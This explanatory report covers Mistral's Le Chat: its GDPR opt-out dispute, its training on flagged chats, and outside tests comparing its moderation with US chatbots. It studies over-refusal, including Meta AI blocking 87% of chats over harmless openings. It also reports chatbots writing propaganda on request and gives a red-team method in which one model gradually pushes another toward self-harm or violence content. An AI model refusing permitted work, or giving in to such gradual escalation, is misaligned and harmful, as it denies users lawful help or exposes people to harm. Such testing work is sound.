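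Mistral's privacy policy partly supports both sides. Any user could object for free to the processing of their data, by email, by letter or through the Help Center. But Mistral mentioned this only in a general list of rights and warned that requests about training had technical limits. Pro users, by contrast, had a switch in their settings. The GDPR also requires companies to make these rights easy to exercise, and Roche's case looks stronger on that point than on price.

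When Mistral introduced the Pro plan, which offered an easier way to opt out, Data Phoenix's *Mistral revamped its AI assistant Le Chat* described charging for an opt-out as common in the industry. However, the blog post about the complaint lists ChatGPT, Grok and Perplexity as services that already let users opt out, in OpenAI's case after the Italian regulator intervened.

No CNIL decision on the complaint is publicly known. By April 2026 free users could opt out on the same terms as Pro users, which is essentially what Roche had wanted. The complaint may have prompted the change, but no public evidence connects the two.

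Mistral has since revised its documents again. ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, lists a Usage Policy dated 11 June 2026 and consumer terms dated 12 October 2026. The rules still differ between Vibe, the API and the command-line tool, as Belfiore (2026) warned that October in *Mistral Vibe et vos données personnelles*.

Under the April 2026 terms, Mistral AI could still train on some conversations after a user opted out. If the user rated an answer with a thumbs up or down, it could train on that exchange. It could also use conversations that its automated moderation had flagged, or that someone had reported as prohibited, to improve its products and enforce the Usage Policy, and the licence users granted covered training on them.

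Developers need real cases of misuse and real false alarms to improve a moderation system, so Mistral has a good reason to want this material. But the exception applies to anything flagged, whether or not it broke a rule. Mistral has not disclosed whether its monitoring uses the same categories as the 2024 classifier. If it does, a question about an illness or a debt could be flagged. Those are the conversations that users who opt out are most likely to want kept private. Limiting the exception to violations confirmed by a human reviewer would protect these users better, but Mistral would lose the false alarms as training examples.

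## How outsiders judged the safeguards beside those of US chatbots

Mistral released no safety results for Le Chat, so outsiders had to test the chatbot themselves, and they tested very little in launch week. The news site Trending Topics found that Le Chat rejected conspiracy theories but gave outdated facts, garbled figures in its summaries and once repeated words endlessly. It compared these faults with those of ChatGPT and Gemini. These were reliability problems, and Mistral had already admitted to outdated answers and "quirks". Rejecting conspiracy theories is also weak evidence of moderation, because a model may reject a false theory just because it has learned the facts.

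Van Bost (2024), in *Mistral's new chatbot*, set out to test Le Chat with three questions on reasoning, writing and coding, plus "a few tricks" to see how well it resisted misuse. Before starting, Van Bost called the terms and conditions a "major red flag", probably because of data access, since the article warns that Le Chat might have access to more than the user's words. A few tricks can show that a safeguard sometimes fails, but not how often it fails or whether ChatGPT would have done better.

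No review from February to April 2024 seems to have tested Le Chat and its US rivals with the same harmful requests, or counted Le Chat's warnings. The first larger tests to include it came later that year from NewsGuard, a US company that rates news sites. One used 57 prompts per chatbot, based on 19 false stories from a Russian disinformation network, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* covered another, in which ten chatbots gave 300 responses to prompts about false news stories. They repeated the falsehood in 90, debunked it in 122 and gave no real answer in 88. NewsGuard pooled the results, so readers could not tell how Le Chat had done.

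### The dispute over refusals

Le Chat appeared during a public argument about moderation. Days earlier, Google had suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users found that it seemed reluctant to draw white people, even when they asked for Vikings, British kings or Nazi soldiers. *We Tested AI Censorship*, a Gizmodo article by Zeff and Germain, reports that many accused Google of pushing a political agenda and that the company called the results a mistake.

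More than five weeks later, with the image tool still off, Zeff and Germain published a test of 20 controversial questions on five chatbots, not including Le Chat. Gemini declined 10 questions, including one asking where Gaza is. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI declined the same 3, about hot-wiring a car, extracting a drug and popular pornography sites. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, declined none. The test was small, and Zeff and Germain did not present it as conclusive. Gemini's result may have reflected Google's caution after the scandal more than its normal policy.

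Critics objected that chatbots were withholding information that anyone could find with a search engine. Micah Hill-Smith, founder of the research firm Artificial Analysis, gave the example of a law student researching crimes, who would have no use for a chatbot that refuses every question about crime.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), of The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, made a fuller case for light moderation in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*. They studied six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but not Le Chat. They accepted that chatbots should not help with child exploitation, weapons, malware or school shootings, but wanted other limits to be narrow and well defined, because limits on a chatbot also restrict what its users can say and find out. They found the chatbots' usage policies even more restrictive than those of social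 media companies, although a chatbot's answer goes only to the person who asked for it, while a social media post goes straight to the public.

Mistral had made a similar argument in a 2023 post quoted by 404 Media, where it called community-backed development "the surest path to fight censorship and bias".

A user can ask for a fake news story and publish it a minute later, which weakens the point about private answers. Also, not every user is an adult who can judge the risks, and Mistral's later terms allowed users as young as 13.

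Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, give one of the better arguments for strict moderation. They say that competition corrects excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. But a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone, and often nobody else hears about the harm. Companies therefore have less commercial reason to fix harmful answers than needless refusals, and Steel and colleagues want the law to set minimum standards.

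Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) describe an opposing pressure on companies, which may restrict more than necessary to protect their reputations or avoid trouble with regulators. Google's conduct after the image episode fits that description. But the three companies the think tank tested in both 2024 and 2025 all refused less the second time, which is consistent with the idea that excessive caution tends to correct itself.

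The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. Both would block help with an attack, and the free-speech side mainly worries about restrictions on lawful opinions. Le Chat's warnings suit requests about those opinions much better than requests for help with an attack.

### Mistral's refusals in 2025

The 2024 study tested chatbots on "soft" hate speech, meaning statements that may hurt members of a group but don't amount to incitement under international human rights law. The prompts asked for the main arguments behind such statements, or for Facebook posts supporting or opposing them. The chatbots refused more than 40% of these prompts and would often argue only one side.

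Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues repeated the exercise between 26 August and 10 September 2025, adding Mistral and more prompts. They gave each of eight models 64 lawful prompts on subjects such as reparations, transgender athletes and the origin of COVID-19. They counted an answer that contradicted the request as a refusal, but not one that complied and added counterarguments. The table gives the share of prompts that the European and US models accepted.

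| Model | Arguments (24 prompts) | Facebook posts (40 prompts) | All 64 | Company's 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |

All six models explained the arguments for every controversial position when asked, but Mistral's model was more willing than its rivals to write Facebook posts advocating those positions. It refused 3 of the 40 posts, while GPT-5 refused 13 and Claude refused 17.

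The test was limited because Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used only English, sent each prompt once and worked through the companies' APIs. They also tried 12 of the prompts on each model by hand in a chat interface and found no significant difference from the API results. That check is very weak for Mistral, since a model that refuses 5% of prompts would on average refuse fewer than one of the 12.

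Despite its willingness to answer, Mistral came only sixth of eight in the think tank's overall ranking, with 45.8% of the available points, behind OpenAI (60.3%), Anthropic (58.6%) and Google (58.4%). Mistral scored 15.2 out of 16 for its answers but zero for openness, for information about training and, surprisingly for a company that had campaigned against censorship, for a public commitment to free expression. The ranking measures how far a company protects expression, not how safe its chatbot is.

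A chatbot that accepts a request may still take sides in its answer. In early 2025 the philosopher Sami Biasoni asked Le Chat a few political questions for an article that Worldcrunch published. By default the chatbot acknowledged that the questions were complex and avoided taking sides. When Biasoni told it to answer sincerely in no more than five lines, it said that systemic oppression does exist in France. It also described antifascist movements as a possibly "necessary response" to the far right, but said that far-right nativist movements could be seen as an attack on democratic values.

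Biasoni concluded that Le Chat had a "neo-progressive" lean, like its US competitors, though with more nuance and prudence. The contrast between the two movements is suggestive, but the questions came from Biasoni's own definition of "wokeism", and different questions might have given another result. Biasoni also faulted Le Chat for disagreeing with most French people about systemic racism, which is not evidence that its answer was wrong. The more useful finding is that a short instruction was enough to replace balanced answers with opinions. If users can change the answers so easily, it would be hard for Mistral to guarantee its goal of "as little opinionated as possible".

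### False claims

By August 2025, the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's monitor no longer declined to answer any of its prompts. NewsGuard (2025), which published scores by name for the first time, reported that the chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. Le Chat repeated them in 36.67% of cases, ChatGPT in 40%, Gemini in 16.67% and Claude in 10%, according to The Decoder.

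These percentages are consistent with 30 prompts per chatbot, the number used in the 2024 monitor. If each chatbot was given 30, Le Chat failed 11 times and ChatGPT 12, which is no real difference. Claude failed 3 times, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. Since no chatbot refused anything, Claude and Gemini must have done better by correcting the claims, so a chatbot can evidently spread fewer falsehoods without refusing more.

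NewsGuard tested the free version of Le Chat more closely in April 2026, with ten false claims about the Iran war that state-aligned networks or outlets from Russia, China or Iran had started or spread. Blachez (2026), in *Mistral's Le Chat, Europe's Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods*, reports the results for three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | False answers in English | False answers in French |
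|---|---|---|
| Neutral question about the claim | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Question that assumes the claim is true | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Request for content that spreads the claim | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The headline figure of about half therefore combines very different situations. A user who asked neutrally usually got a correct answer. The last row is the most relevant to moderation, because there the user openly wanted material such as a breaking-news story, and Le Chat usually wrote it. A refusal would have been appropriate and would have affected honest users almost not at all. Blachez did not test US chatbots on the same claims, so these numbers can't show that Le Chat was worse.

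Web search caused part of the problem. When asked about an invented typhus outbreak on a French aircraft carrier, Le Chat cited a site from the Pravda network, a large group of sites that spread pro-Kremlin propaganda. The February 2024 beta had no internet access, so it could not have failed this way.

A comparison with US chatbots followed in July 2026, after Le Chat had become Vibe. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots with ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. When only neutral and leading questions are counted, Vibe repeated the claims 38% of the time across the two languages, compared with 13% for ChatGPT. DeepSeek, the only Chinese chatbot tested, had the highest rate, at 40%. Vibe repeated the claims twice as often in Mandarin as in English, which implies rates of about 50% and 25%.

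Mistral's spokesperson, Howard Cohen, replied that the company filtered disinformation sources out of its training data and blacklisted untrustworthy domains, and that Vibe relied on vetted websites. But Lin and Blachez found that Vibe, when asked in Mandarin, cited Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, to support the false claim that millions of Taiwanese citizens had signed a petition to impeach their president.

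NewsGuard sells data for use in AI guardrails, so it has some commercial interest in finding failures. But researchers at the Institute of the Estonian Language reached a similar conclusion about Mistral. They asked 60 models 75 questions in three languages about 14 themes of Russian propaganda, and scored each answer from 1 for amplifying a misleading claim to 5 for a balanced response. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that all four Mistral models scored below 40%, and that at least 12 of their answers referred to sanctioned outlets such as Russia Today. Vulnerability to propaganda is the best-supported criticism of Mistral's recent chatbots, though it concerns their sources as much as their safeguards.

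### Harmful requests

Mistral does better on the only benchmark of harmful requests that allows a comparison. MLCommons, an industry group, built AILuminate to grade AI systems on how often their answers violate its safety rules. The grades are relative to a reference set of good open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations as the reference, and "Very Good" means fewer than half as many.

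MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* graded Claude 3.5 Sonnet "Very Good" in English, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro "Good". Ministral 8B, a small Mistral model, also earned "Good" when a moderation system checked its output. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) reported that MLCommons added a French version on 11 February 2025. Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation earned "Very Good" on the French test.

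These grades suggest that Mistral's models could compete with US systems once a developer had added moderation, but they do not show that Le Chat used the same settings. The grades are based only on violations, so a system that refused many harmless requests could still earn a good grade.

### How much protection the consumer version adds

Several of these tests used an API, while most people use a consumer app, which may have extra safeguards. Steel and colleagues measured the difference between the two for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in May and June 2026. They also tested the Meta AI app, which had no public API at the time. They did not test Mistral.

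Outside testers ran 420 conversations in English and French, covering six kinds of harm from a Canadian bill, such as inciting violence or encouraging a child to self-harm. In each conversation, one AI model played a determined user who began with something harmless and gradually pushed towards the harmful goal. A second model, from a company outside the test, judged the answers. The chatbot failed a conversation if it gave a convincing and specific harmful answer.

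| Chatbot | Failures through the API | Failures in the consumer version |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | about 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

The Claude figure for the consumer version is the average of 10% in English and 3% in French.

Only ChatGPT's app did clearly better than its API. The app mostly ran a smaller model than the one Steel and colleagues tested through the API, so the improvement may come from the model, added safeguards or both. Gemini's app added essentially nothing. Claude's low rates seem to come from the model's training, since its added filters blocked almost no conversations. The researchers ran the API tests through an intermediary service, which might have changed how the models behaved.

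Meta AI got its low rate differently, through a filter that blocked 87% of its conversations, mostly in reaction to the harmless opening messages. This blocking protects users from harmful answers, but it is also the kind of needless refusal that the free-speech side complains about.

In 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations, the chatbot offered a crisis line or similar help, but in 3 of those 49 it still went on to produce the harmful content. It produced such content in 37% of the conversations where it offered no help. The help itself may not have made the difference, since a cautious chatbot is likely both to offer help and to withhold harmful content. A notice and a harmful answer can appear in the same conversation, so anyone testing a chatbot that gives warnings, such as Le Chat, has to check the answers as well.

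Results like these also go out of date quickly. When Google replaced one Gemini model during the audit, the overall failure rate through the API rose only from 58% to 62%, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, and failures on cyberbullying rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Because a single update can change results this much, tests of Mistral's models from 2025 and 2026 are a poor guide to how the beta of February 2024 handled any particular kind of request.
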